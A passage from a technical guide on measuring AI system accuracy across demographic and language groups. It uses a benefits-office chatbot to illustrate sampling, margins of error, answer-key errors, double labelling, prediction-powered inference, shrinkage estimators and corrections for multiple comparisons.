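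Searching within one language avoids simply finding again that System A is bad at Vietnamese. Suppose the worst English cluster contains 20 enquiries and System A got five of them wrong. That is an error rate of 25%, compared with 8% for English as a whole. Most of the messages mention somebody moving into or out of the applicant's home, and a change of household could plausibly confuse the assistant.

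The finding could easily be due to chance. System A made 64 errors in English. If they had fallen at random across 40 clusters of 20 messages, at least one cluster would have had five or more errors about half the time. Because the search picks the worst cluster, that cluster's error rate is likely to overstate the real problem. Reading the messages doesn't solve this, because people can find a theme in almost any 20 enquiries.

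Like any exploratory finding, the pattern therefore needs a test on new enquiries. If System A gets 22 of 100 new household-change enquiries wrong and 8 of 100 other enquiries wrong, the office has found a real weakness. If it gets only 9 of the household-change enquiries wrong, the original cluster was probably due to chance. An office that can't easily collect more cases can set aside half of its existing ones before searching for patterns and look at them only for this test.

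### When nobody knows who belongs to a group

Many systems don't record their users' age, education or ethnicity. Asking people directly is usually best, because official records can be wrong and guesses can be even less accurate. The British face recognition tests used volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The volunteers stated their own ethnicity and agreed to the use of their photographs. Recruiting volunteers avoids collecting sensitive data from everyone who uses a service, but they may differ from real users.

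Evaluators who lack group labels often use proxies. In 2019 NIST had race recorded for its mugshots but only country of birth for its other photographs. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) therefore restricts the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration, where country of birth may be a reasonable substitute for race. A benefits office in a city with many immigrants could not make that assumption about its applicants.

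Wrong guesses about who belongs to which group usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose System A answers 92% of fluent writers correctly and 72% of those with limited English, and the office guesses who has limited English from their surnames. If 30% of the people it puts in the limited-English group are fluent, that group's measured accuracy rises to 78%. If 5% of the people it puts in the fluent group have limited English, the fluent group's measured accuracy falls to 91%. The 20-point gap then looks like 13 points. This assumes that the wrongly sorted people are typical of their true group. If they aren't, the measured gap could be either too small or too large.

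The categories may be in dispute. Race and gender are social categories whose boundaries vary by place and period, as Barocas and colleagues discuss, and assigning people to them by appearance can be offensive as well as inaccurate. Even skin tone and hairstyle, which may seem more objective, require somebody to decide where "dark" or "short" begins, and lighting affects how dark skin looks in a photograph. Evaluators still need racial categories to find out whether a system discriminates by race. If they want to know whether a camera handles dark skin, they should measure skin tone and not call it race.

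Some people may not want to be in such a dataset, because a list of people in a vulnerable group can be used against them. The office can reduce this risk by making the question optional, storing the answers apart from case files and not publishing results for groups so small that neighbours could identify someone. It should report people who decline to answer as a separate "not stated" group, because dropping them would hide any worse service they get.

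### How development teams choose

For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) interviewed product managers and ran planning workshops. The 33 participants came from ten teams at three technology companies. Seven teams completed the workshops, where each planned an evaluation by group for its own product. Each team listed far more groups than it could test, and the teams debated most about which groups to prioritize.

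Teams wanted to start with the most severe harms, but many had no regular way to ask affected people which harms those were. They relied on their own experience or considered collecting data from colleagues, whom one participant described as "people who type like us". Privacy rules often kept teams from getting demographic data about their actual users.

Convenience and business interests then influenced the choice. Three of the seven teams considered starting with gaps that were easy to fix. One gave the example of British English speakers, who are unlikely to be the people a text prediction system serves worst. Others considered which failures might make headlines, or which customers and markets brought in the most money. Madaio and colleagues argue that such priorities can deepen existing inequalities, because the groups with the least data and money come last.

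The study is small, and many participants worked on language products, so it can't establish how common these habits are. But it shows why a developer should explain its choice of groups. Several participants asked for a company-wide list of groups that each team would have to consider and could adapt to its product, partly because every team was inventing its own list.

### A short fixed list and an exploratory list

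Testers can't report results for every possible group. Five attributes with four values each make 4⁵, or 1,024, full combinations, so a test of 1,000 cases would have fewer than one case per combination on average. Taking the attributes one at a time gives only 20 groups, and taking them in pairs gives 160. But if a tester checks all 160 groups at the usual 5% significance level, about eight will look unusual by chance even if the system treats everybody alike.

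A workable rule is to fix a short list of groups before seeing any results and treat everything else as exploratory. A group belongs on the list if somebody can name the harm that worse performance would cause and say what the office would do about it. Combinations of attributes have to meet the same standard, and there must be a specific reason to expect problems with that combination. The availability of data should not decide which groups are listed. If the office can't test a group that belongs on the list, the report should mark it "not tested" so that readers don't assume the system performs well for that group.

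For the benefits office, the fixed list might be:

| Group or condition | Reason for including it | How the office identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| English, Spanish, Vietnamese | System A's accuracy differed widely in the first test | Language of the enquiry, checked by a person |
| Phone or computer | Phone messages may omit details | Software log |
| Vietnamese on a phone | Applicants may leave out accents, which changes the meaning of words | Language and log together |
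| Eligibility, documents, deadlines | A wrong deadline can cost an applicant a payment | A caseworker marks the topic |
| Limited schooling | Chatbots have given such users worse answers | Optional question, with a "not stated" group |

The office would report every row, including those without a gap, and would need enough cases in each to support a conclusion. Time of day, message length, age and the clusters from the error search would go on the exploratory list. The report should state how many exploratory breakdowns the tester tried, because one striking result out of five is stronger evidence than one out of 200. An exploratory group joins the fixed list only after its gap appears again in new cases. If household changes pass that test, they get their own row in the next evaluation.

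## Sampling and labelling the test cases

The office has to report a result for every row of its fixed list, but its first test included only 50 Vietnamese enquiries. Another 50, collected in the same way, would probably have given System A a different score by chance. Using more cases reduces the effect of chance, but not the errors caused by a biased choice of cases or a careless marker.

### Margins of error

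The *standard error* of a score measures how much the score would typically vary if a tester drew many samples of the same size from the same source. For an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ independent cases,

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

For Vietnamese, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 6.9 percentage points. A *95% confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. If testers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the system's accuracy over all the enquiries they were drawing from.

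| | Cases | Accuracy | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 800 | 92% | 1.0 | 92% ± 1.9 |
| Spanish | 150 | 82% | 3.1 | 82% ± 6.1 |
| Vietnamese | 50 | 60% | 6.9 | 60% ± 13.6 |

Halving a margin takes four times as many cases. To bring the Vietnamese margin down to 5 points, the office would need about 370 enquiries.

The standard error of a gap between two groups is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The gap between English and Vietnamese is 32 points, give or take 13.7, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the smaller Vietnamese group, so even 10,000 English enquiries would only reduce the margin to 13.6.

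The formula understates uncertainty in small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 cases and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a system gets 20 cases out of 20 right, the formula gives a margin of zero, which would mean the system never fails. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which common statistical software can calculate, or a simple Bayesian alternative. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

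The formula also treats every case as independent. Suppose the 50 Vietnamese enquiries came from 25 applicants who wrote twice each, and System A always got both of an applicant's enquiries right or both wrong. The test would contain only 25 independent results, and the margin would be 19.2 points instead of 13.6. The interval also doesn't include variation between repeated runs of the same test.

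### How many cases to collect

Before comparing two groups, a tester has to settle on two probabilities. The *significance level* is the chance of declaring a gap when there isn't one, usually 5%. The *power* is the chance of detecting a gap of a given size if it exists, often 80%. A measured gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the measured gap to clear that bar 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Solving for the number of cases in each group gives

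$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [a_1(1-a_1) + a_2(1-a_2)]}{(a_1 - a_2)^2}$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two true accuracies. Telling 85% from 80% takes 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.16) / 0.0025, or about 900 cases in each group. Telling 85% from 75% takes about 250, and 85% from 65% about 70.

With only 50 cases in each group, a tester would detect a true difference between 85% and 80% about one time in ten. Finding "no significant difference" in a test that small is therefore very weak evidence that the system treats the two groups equally.

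The benefits office's claim is a little easier to test because it compares each language with a fixed threshold of 85%, which has no sampling error. About 430 applicants per language would be enough to distinguish a true rate of 80% from that threshold. If a group is too small for this, the office can run the pilot longer, accept detecting only larger shortfalls, or use methods that also draw on data from other groups.

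### Oversampling small groups

Suppose the office received 20,000 enquiries last quarter and its caseworkers have time to mark 1,000 of them. A simple random sample would include only about 50 in Vietnamese. The office can instead sample at random within each language, taking a larger fraction of the smaller groups.

| | Received | Marked | Enquiries each marked one stands for | Margin, simple draw | Margin, oversampled |
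|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 16,000 | 300 | 53.3 | ±1.9 | ±3.1 |
| Spanish | 3,000 | 300 | 10 | ±6.1 | ±4.3 |
| Vietnamese | 1,000 | 400 | 2.5 | ±13.6 | ±4.8 |
| **Overall** | 20,000 | 1,000 | | ±1.9 | ±2.6 |

The Vietnamese result becomes much more precise, while the English and overall results become slightly less precise. But the plain average of the 1,000 marks is now about 76%, because 40% of the marked enquiries are in Vietnamese. To get the overall accuracy, the office has to weight each marked enquiry by the number of enquiries it represents, which brings the figure back to 88.9%.

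An automatic grader can help to spread human marking across the responses in a language. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted AI responses into bands by an automatic score and drew responses for human marking from each band. They recommend starting by drawing from each band in proportion to its size. Concentrating the human marking on some bands improved the estimates in some of their datasets, but worsened them where the grader's confidence was high and human judgements still varied. An office that skipped answers its grader scored with high confidence would risk worse estimates, especially in a language the grader handles badly.

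### A known chance of selection

The weight of a case is one divided by its chance of selection. Each Vietnamese enquiry had a 400 in 1,000 chance, so its weight is 2.5. The method therefore needs a *probability sample*, in which every case has a known chance of selection above zero. Conversations that reach a human reviewer because somebody complained or a filter flagged them don't meet this requirement.

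Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, showed the effect of ignoring unequal sampling rates, using a collection of conversations called PRISM. People in these conversations rated every chatbot response from 1 to 100 and chose which chatbot or response to continue with. Chosen responses averaged 81.7 and rejected ones 54.1. Kawano and colleagues treated the 68,371 rated responses as the whole population, so they knew the true average in each of 63 categories. They then drew samples in which a rejected response was almost twice as likely to appear as a chosen one, and analysed them as if the draw had been purely random. They repeated this 100 times.

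The estimates were biased, and larger samples did not reduce the bias because they contained the same distorted mix. If half of all responses were chosen ones, the true average would be 67.9, but the sample average would settle near 63.8 however many ratings it included. A larger sample also produces a narrower interval around that wrong value. The 95% intervals missed the true value far more than 5% of the time.

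A distortion of ordinary size was enough to do this. At the smallest sampling rate Kawano and colleagues describe, 5% of responses, the correlation between a response's rating and its selection had a magnitude of only about 0.03, and the resulting bias was typical of an online survey that anyone can choose to join. Because they had set the selection rates, they could have removed the bias with weights. An office that reviews only complaints doesn't know its selection rates and can't work them out from the marked conversations. If Vietnamese speakers complain half as often as English speakers about equally bad answers, the complaints file will make System A look better in Vietnamese than it is.

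A random sample from last quarter supports a claim about next March only if applicants and rules stay much the same. It also excludes people who gave up before sending an enquiry. Still, drawing at random from a log takes little effort, and few test builders use any form of random sampling. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 published language model benchmarks and found that only 17.1% used any random sampling and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

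### Errors in answer keys and tests

Good sampling doesn't fix a test that marks right answers wrong. MMLU is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. In a December 2026 preprint, Liang Yue and Eric Vance compared twelve models' answers to 5,406 of its questions, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the official one. The official answer was wrong for 63 of them, and the researchers could not resolve the other six. The models' shared answer was right for 61 of the 63.

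However, unanimous disagreement among the twelve models caught only 34 of the 85 wrong answers that experts had previously corrected in the same set. The 29 newly discovered errors bring the total to at least 114, about 2% of the questions. Errors at this rate make little difference to a model that scores 60%, but they could easily determine the order of two models that both score above 90%.

Models can also agree on a wrong answer. On three sets of medical questions, *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that when all eight of a system's attempts gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 13% to 22% of the time, judged by the official answers. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% if their mistakes had been unrelated. Faulty official answers probably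 inflate both figures, but models that learned from similar data can also make the same mistakes. When models agree on an answer that differs from the official one, that is a good reason to have a person check the official answer rather than change it automatically.

Programming tests have similar faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve any of the 138 consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any faults they found. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems, although three experts had independently reviewed every problem before the benchmark came out. In 35.5%, the tests were so strict that they rejected working solutions. One required a function called `get_annotation`,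 which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

The 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests are more common among those. The 82 faulty problems it found are 16% of the full 500, but the true share could be higher because nobody audited the rest in this way. OpenAI's selection may also explain why METR found only one wrongly rejected change in the 27 problems it checked.

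OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. After a similar audit, it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too and withdrew the recommendation. Benchmarks written by experts can also contain many errors. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, but a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

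### How wrong marks change a gap

Marking errors are often more common in some groups than in others, which can skew a comparison between groups, whereas evenly spread errors would mostly blur it. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions are faulty in some way, but found faults in 57% of the virology questions it examined. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) looked at a test in which ten people had answered each question about an image, and found that the official answer was in dispute for 0.2% of yes-or-no questions, 20% of questions about numbers and 34% of the others.

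The effect on a group's score is

$$m = a(1 - e) + (1 - a)h$$

where $m$ is the measured accuracy, $a$ is the true accuracy, $e$ is the share of right answers marked wrong, and $h$ is the share of wrong answers marked right. Suppose System A is really 90% accurate in both English and Vietnamese, and the marker never accepts a wrong answer but rejects 2% of right answers in English and 12% in Vietnamese. The measured scores are 88% and 79%, a gap of 9 points that doesn't exist.

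Software that grades answers by comparing text can easily reject right ones. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* mentions a grader that marked "5 dollars" wrong because the official answer used a dollar sign. If the official answer is "1,200", a grader could likewise reject "1.200", the usual way to write that number in Vietnamese. The share of right answers rejected varies greatly even within one language. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), matching answers against a short official list rejected 37% to 39% of right answers on one set of questions and 4% to 13% on two others.

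Lenient marking can hide gaps in accuracy between groups. Suppose System A is 92% accurate in English and 72% in Vietnamese, and the only person available to mark the Vietnamese answers speaks the language but doesn't know the benefits rules. If this person accepts half of the wrong answers because they sound fluent, the measured Vietnamese accuracy is 86%, and the gap appears to be 6 points instead of 20.

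### Labelling a sample twice

To find out whether its marks are equally good in each language, the office can have two people label some of the same answers:

1. Write the marking rules, with examples in each language, before anyone marks an answer.
2. Draw about 100 marked answers at random from each language, or take all of them if there are fewer. Include answers marked right as well as wrong, because an audit of failures alone can only raise the score.
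3. Give each answer to two caseworkers who read the language and know the rules. They work separately, without seeing the original mark or any automatic score, and may answer "can't tell".
4. Have a third caseworker settle disagreements and record whether the fault lay with the marker, the official answer or an ambiguous enquiry.
5. For each language, report how often the two caseworkers agreed, how often they couldn't tell, and how often the original mark was wrong in each direction.
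6. Correct any faulty official answers and rescore every system on them.

With 100 answers per language, the test has roughly an 80% chance of distinguishing a 12% rate of wrong marks from a 2% rate, according to the sample-size formula. Labelling everything twice would be more thorough, but it would halve the number of enquiries in the test because caseworker hours are fixed.

Step 3 follows the order of work in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, in which engineers formed their own view of a task before reading the automated analysis. Step 5 covers more than the agreement rate because two languages can have similar rates but differ in other ways. In *METC* (2026), a study of software that classifies grammatical errors, pairs of annotators agreed on the type of error about 65% of the time in English and 64% in German, but they set aside 19% of the English assignments as impossible to annotate,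 compared with 3% of the German ones.

High agreement can also mislead. Two markers who each label a random 90% of answers as right will agree 82% of the time, so the office should look separately at the answers that at least one of them labelled wrong. Caseworkers can also agree because they rely on the same outdated leaflet, or agree about an outcome that is a poor measure of what applicants need.

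The results allow a rough correction, found by solving the formula above for the true accuracy:

$$a = \frac{m - h}{1 - e - h}$$

Suppose the check shows that the original markers accepted 5% of wrong answers in both languages, but rejected 2% of right answers in English and 12% in Vietnamese. Correcting for these errors raises System A's score from 92% to 93.5% in English and from 60% to 66.3% in Vietnamese, which narrows the gap from 32 points to 27. The corrected scores are less certain than they look, because the error rates are estimated from small samples. The first test had only 50 Vietnamese answers, so the office would do better to mark them all again.

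## Estimating performance for small groups

Marking the 50 Vietnamese answers again would remove some marking errors, but the score would still have a margin of 13.6 points either side. If the caseworkers have no time to mark more answers, the office can narrow the margin by adding automatic marks or by using results from other groups. Automatic marks are safer, because the group's own human marks can be used to correct them. Results from other groups sometimes help more, but they can hide a failure in the group the office is worried about.

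### Using the group's own labels

A *direct estimate* for a group uses only that group's labelled cases. The simplest one is the weighted sample mean,

$$\hat a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S} w_i \, y_i$$

where $N$ is the number of cases in the group, $S$ is the sample that people marked, $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $w_i$ is the number of cases that each marked one stands for. If the office marks a random 50 of last quarter's 1,000 Vietnamese enquiries, each stands for 20, and 30 right answers give 20 × 30 / 1,000, or 60%. The method is right on average over repeated samples, but imprecise when labels are few.

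*Prediction-powered inference* adds an automatic judge, usually a language model, that marks every answer. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced the method under this name and noted that survey statisticians had long used the same formula for averages. For a fixed set of cases, the estimate is

$$\hat a_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} (y_i - f_i)$$

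where $f_i$ is the judge's mark and $n$ is the number of human labels. The first term is the judge's average over all the cases. The second is the average difference between the human marks and the judge's marks on the labelled cases. Suppose the judge accepts 65% of the 1,000 Vietnamese answers. Among the 50 labelled ones it accepts 33, while the caseworkers accept 30, so the judge is 6 points too generous. The corrected estimate is 59%.

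This correction removes the judge's bias however large it is, as long as the labelled cases are a random draw and the same version of the judge marks everything. The precision depends on how closely the judge agrees with people. The 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{y-f}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{y-f}$ is the variance of the differences between human and automatic marks and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of the automatic marks. If the judge wrongly accepted four of the 50 labelled answers and wrongly rejected one, the margin shrinks from 13.6 points to about 9. The office would have to mark about 110 answers to get the same margin from labels alone.

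Estimates from an uncorrected judge can be badly wrong. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) took 414 to 494 human votes on each of three pairs of chatbots and had two language models judge the same answers. They hid 90% of the human votes, estimated how often people preferred the first chatbot, and repeated this 1,000 times with different votes hidden. With an uncorrected judge, the 90% interval never contained the true share for three of the six combinations of judge and chatbot pair. Prediction-powered intervals contained it about as often as they should, or slightly more often.

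Chen and colleagues also tested the Rogan-Gladen estimator, the correction that the office applied to its markers. It uses the share of right answers rejected, $e$, and the share of wrong answers accepted, $h$. With only 40 to 50 human votes, its intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for prediction-powered inference. The formula divides by $1 - e - h$, which was as low as 0.14 for these judges, so small mistakes in $e$ and $h$ had a large effect on the result.

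### Tuning the correction

The tuned version of prediction-powered inference, PPI++, lets the evaluator decide how much to rely on the judge:

$$\hat a_{\text{tuned}} = \bar y_S + \lambda \, (\bar f_{\text{all}} - \bar f_S)$$

Here $\bar y_S$ is the average human mark on the labelled cases, and $\bar f_{\text{all}}$ and $\bar f_S$ are the judge's averages on all cases and on the labelled ones. The judge accepted 66% of the labelled Vietnamese answers and 65% of all of them, which suggests the sample was slightly easier than the full set. The estimate therefore falls $\lambda$ percentage points below 60%. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 leaves out the judge's marks, and setting it to 1 gives the untuned version. The usual choice is the slope of a line predicting human marks from the judge's marks, which is about 0.8 here and gives 59.2%. In the chatbot comparisons, the tuned version's intervals were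 only 27 to 30 points wide.

An office that has already used automatic scores to choose which answers to mark has less to gain from these methods. Liu and colleagues sorted responses into ten score bands before drawing labels, and found that even the best possible linear correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%. When they estimated a separate correction for each band from the labels, the squared error on human preferences rose by 3% to 9%. Their main tests labelled a quarter of the responses, far more than the office can mark. In one dataset with only 100 labels across four groups, five bands per group worked better than ten.

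### Shrinking towards a prediction

*Shrinkage* pulls a noisy group estimate towards a value predicted from other groups. A standard method is the Fay-Herriot model, which two statisticians published in 1979 for estimating incomes in small places from census data. Its estimate is

$$\hat a_{\text{FH}} = g\,z + (1-g)\,p, \qquad g = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + d}$$

where $z$ is the direct estimate, $p$ is the predicted value, $d$ is the sampling variance of the direct estimate (its standard error squared), and $s^2$ is the variance of the groups' true accuracies around their predicted values. The weight $g$ is close to 1 if the group has many labels, so the direct estimate hardly moves. It is close to 0 if the direct estimate is very noisy compared with the real differences between groups.

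Suppose the vendor has results for System A in 30 other languages. A regression on how much text each language has online predicts 80% for Vietnamese, and the true accuracies typically differ from their predictions by about 4 points, so $s^2$ is 0.04², or 0.0016. With 30 right answers out of 50, $d$ is 0.6 × 0.4 / 50, or 0.0048. Then $g$ is 0.0016 / 0.0064, or 0.25, and the estimate is 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 80, or 75%. The office couldn't do this with its own three languages, because three groups are too few to estimate how much groups vary.

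If the true accuracy is 60%, shrinkage has hidden the failure by raising the estimate to 75%. If we treat the prediction and $s^2$ as known, the variance of the new estimate is $g \times d$, or 0.0012, so the 95% interval runs from 68% to 82%. That interval excludes the true value, but it looks more trustworthy than the direct interval because it is half as wide.

If true accuracies stay within a few points of their predictions, an unlucky sample explains the 60% better than a true accuracy 20 points below the prediction does. Over many languages, the shrunken estimates will be closer to the truth on average. But Vietnamese may differ for a reason that the regression leaves out, such as applicants typing without accents. Evaluators often single out a small group because they suspect such a reason.

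The office can protect itself in several ways:

- **Print both estimates.** The report should give the direct estimate, its margin and the number of labels next to the shrunken estimate and $g$. For Vietnamese, that is 60% ± 13.6 from 50 answers, and 75% after shrinkage with a weight of 0.25 on the group's own data.
- **Check the distance from the prediction.** If the model is right, direct estimates should scatter around their predictions with a variance of $s^2 + d$, which means a standard deviation of 8 points here. The Vietnamese score is 2.5 standard deviations away, and only about one group in 80 should be that far off.
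- **Change the assumptions.** If true accuracies typically fall 10 points from their predictions instead of 4, the estimate drops from 75% to 66%.
- **Mark more answers where the two estimates disagree.** With 400 labels and the same 60% score, $g$ would rise to 0.73 and the estimate would be 65%.
- **Decide about a named group on its direct estimate.** Shrunken estimates are better suited to questions about many groups at once, such as which of 30 languages to investigate first.

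### How much each estimator gains

Kawano and colleagues compared these estimators on data where they knew the model's true performance. They took 9,324 questions from five benchmarks, covering 34 task types, for which all of the answers given by Microsoft's phi-4 model had been marked. They then ran the estimators using the marks for only 10% of the questions, about 27 per task type, and repeated the draw 100 times.

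The automatic scores came from other models' past results on the same questions. One score was whether a small model specialised in maths had answered correctly, another was whether a small general model had, and a third was the share of about 2,200 earlier models that had. The table gives the typical error in percentage points as root mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight than small ones.

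| Estimator | Maths model's answers | General model's answers | Share of earlier models correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Prediction-powered, untuned | 10.6 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Fay-Herriot on labels alone | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Fay-Herriot on tuned estimates | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| The same, also grouping task types by benchmark | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

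With either weak score, untuned prediction-powered inference was worse than using the labels alone, because the method helps only if the differences between the two sets of marks vary less than the human marks do. The variance of the differences is $\sigma_y^2 + \sigma_f^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_y\sigma_f$, where $\sigma_y^2$ is the variance of the human marks, $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the other set, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. This is smaller than $\sigma_y^2$ only if $\rho$ exceeds $\sigma_f/(2\sigma_y)$, which is 0.5 when the two sets vary equally. The two small models' answers had correlations of 0.31 and 0.33 with phi-4's results, while the share of earlier models had a correlation of 0.61. Tuning prevented the loss by reducing $\lambda$ to about a third for the weak scores.

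The best estimator had an error of 5.9 points, close to the error of about 5.5 points from using labels alone with twice as many labels. Most of the improvement came from good predictions, because when Kawano and colleagues shrank the labels-only estimates towards a single overall average, the error fell only from 8.2 to 8.0. The choice of predictor also mattered, although the correlations didn't show this. The two small models were about equally informative on individual questions, but the general model's average for each task type was a better predictor of phi-4's average. The maths model did well on maths and poorly at following instructions, so its averages were misleading for some task types.

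These errors are averages over all 34 task types, and Kawano and colleagues point out that a poor prediction does the most harm in the smallest groups. The 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time, but this is also an average, so the intervals for a single task type could miss in almost every draw without changing the average much.

### Choosing an estimator from one sample

An office with one sample doesn't know the true accuracies, so it can't check directly which estimator did best. It could split its labels into five parts, fit each estimator on four of them and compare the results with direct estimates from the fifth, holding out each part in turn. But each held-out part is small, so its direct estimates are noisy, and the comparison counts that noise as part of the estimator's error.

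Kawano and colleagues developed a correction that subtracts this noise. They tested it by treating the PRISM ratings as traffic from one service and dividing them into 63 groups by chatbot and type of conversation. They sampled 10% of the ratings, about 108 per group, and had a small language model predict every rating, which cost about six dollars.

In the sample described in detail, the corrected score ranked all seven candidate estimators in the right order. Over 100 samples, it overstated the chosen estimator's error by 7% on average. The uncorrected comparison made the error look four times as large as it was, and reserving half the labels for checking made it look 2.6 times as large. The estimators chosen using the uncorrected comparison were equally good, so the benefit of the correction is that an office can better judge how far to trust the chosen estimates and whether it has enough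 labels.

The estimator that scored best in that sample used Fay-Herriot shrinkage with the language model's predictions and facts about each response. Over the 100 samples, its typical error was 1.5 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 2.5 for labels alone. One of the facts it used was whether the user had chosen the response over the alternatives, which strongly predicts the rating but which a benefits office wouldn't know. The validation score also weighted each group by its traffic, so an estimator can score best overall while doing badly in a small group. The office should therefore look at the score for Vietnamese separately, even though it will be noisy.

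### Two other ways to use related groups

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, address groups that combine several attributes. Their model starts from an overall average and adds an effect for each attribute, an effect for the exact combination, and effects for relevant facts such as earlier hospital visits:

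$$a = \theta_0 + \theta_{\text{race}} + \theta_{\text{age}} + \theta_{\text{sex}} + \theta_{\text{combination}} + \dots$$

The fitting method, the lasso, penalises large effects and sets many effects to zero. The model reproduces the direct estimates if there is no penalty, and gives every group the same value if the penalty is very large. Herlihy and colleagues use cross-validation to choose a penalty between these extremes. An estimate for Hispanic women over 80 can then draw on data from other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80.

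They tested this on a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 from 73,988 admissions and divided each sample into 32 groups by race, age and sex. One sample had only six Hispanic women over 80, and nearly half of its groups had fewer than 25 patients. The regression was considerably more accurate than the direct estimates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

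Simple shrinkage towards an overall average did almost as well here, although it barely helped with phi-4. The formula for $g$ suggests why, since $d$ is large compared with $s^2$ when groups are tiny and differ little, and pooling then removes a lot of noise. Phi-4's accuracy probably varied so much between task types that the overall average was a poor guide to its accuracy on any one of them.

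The regression can also make the worst-served group look better. Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed the Stanford speech recognition data, in which Black men had the highest error rates and white women the lowest, and their method moved both estimates towards the average. The estimates moved further when they averaged each speaker's recordings first, because the 4,282 recordings came from only 105 people. When they treated the recordings as independent, they found apparently strong evidence that combinations of race and gender had an effect beyond the separate effects of each, but this evidence disappeared in the analysis by speaker. They conclude only that the data can't settle whether such an effect exists. For the rate at which the hospital model missed patients who returned, the intervals for most groups were wide and overlapping, which they take as a sign of too little data, not as evidence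 of equal performance.

A second approach uses data from other groups only to learn how the judge's ratings relate to human ratings. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, studied whether chatbots change their answers to election questions when users mention their race or party. Each of 72 tasks compared one chatbot's answers to 186 questions under two such descriptions of the user. People rated the similarity of 40 pairs of answers per task, and a language model judge rated all 186. For each task, the researchers used the other 71 to learn a curve that converts the judge's ratings into human ones, then corrected the result with the task's own 40 human ratings.

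If the other tasks are misleading, the estimate becomes less precise, but the task's own labels still remove the bias. Emmenegger and colleagues contrast this with shrinkage, which can reduce the average error but make the interval for any single task unreliable. Their intervals were narrower than those from ordinary prediction-powered inference. They couldn't check coverage on these data because the true human averages were unknown, so they checked it in a simulation where one language model stood in for the human raters. In the simulation, estimating $\lambda$ separately for each task made the intervals too narrow when there were few labels, and leaving it at 1 helped. Kawano and colleagues estimated one $\lambda$ from all groups together, and their intervals were reliable with about 27 labels per group.

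The benefits office could use this approach for Vietnamese, but it would need a judge that gives graded scores. When the judge and the caseworkers both mark answers only as right or wrong, a straight line always describes the relationship between their marks completely, and Emmenegger and colleagues prove that a straight-line conversion adds nothing to the tuned version in large samples.

### False alarms from many comparisons

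Better estimates don't prevent false alarms when the office compares many groups. Suppose System A treats 20 groups exactly alike, and the office tests each at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The Holm-Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, whether or not the tests are independent. It uses each test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the measured one if the groups were really alike:

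1. List the 20 p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 / 20, or 0.0025. If it is larger, declare no gaps and stop.
3. Otherwise declare that gap, and compare the next p-value with 0.05 / 19, the one after with 0.05 / 18, and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value that exceeds its limit, and declare no further gaps.

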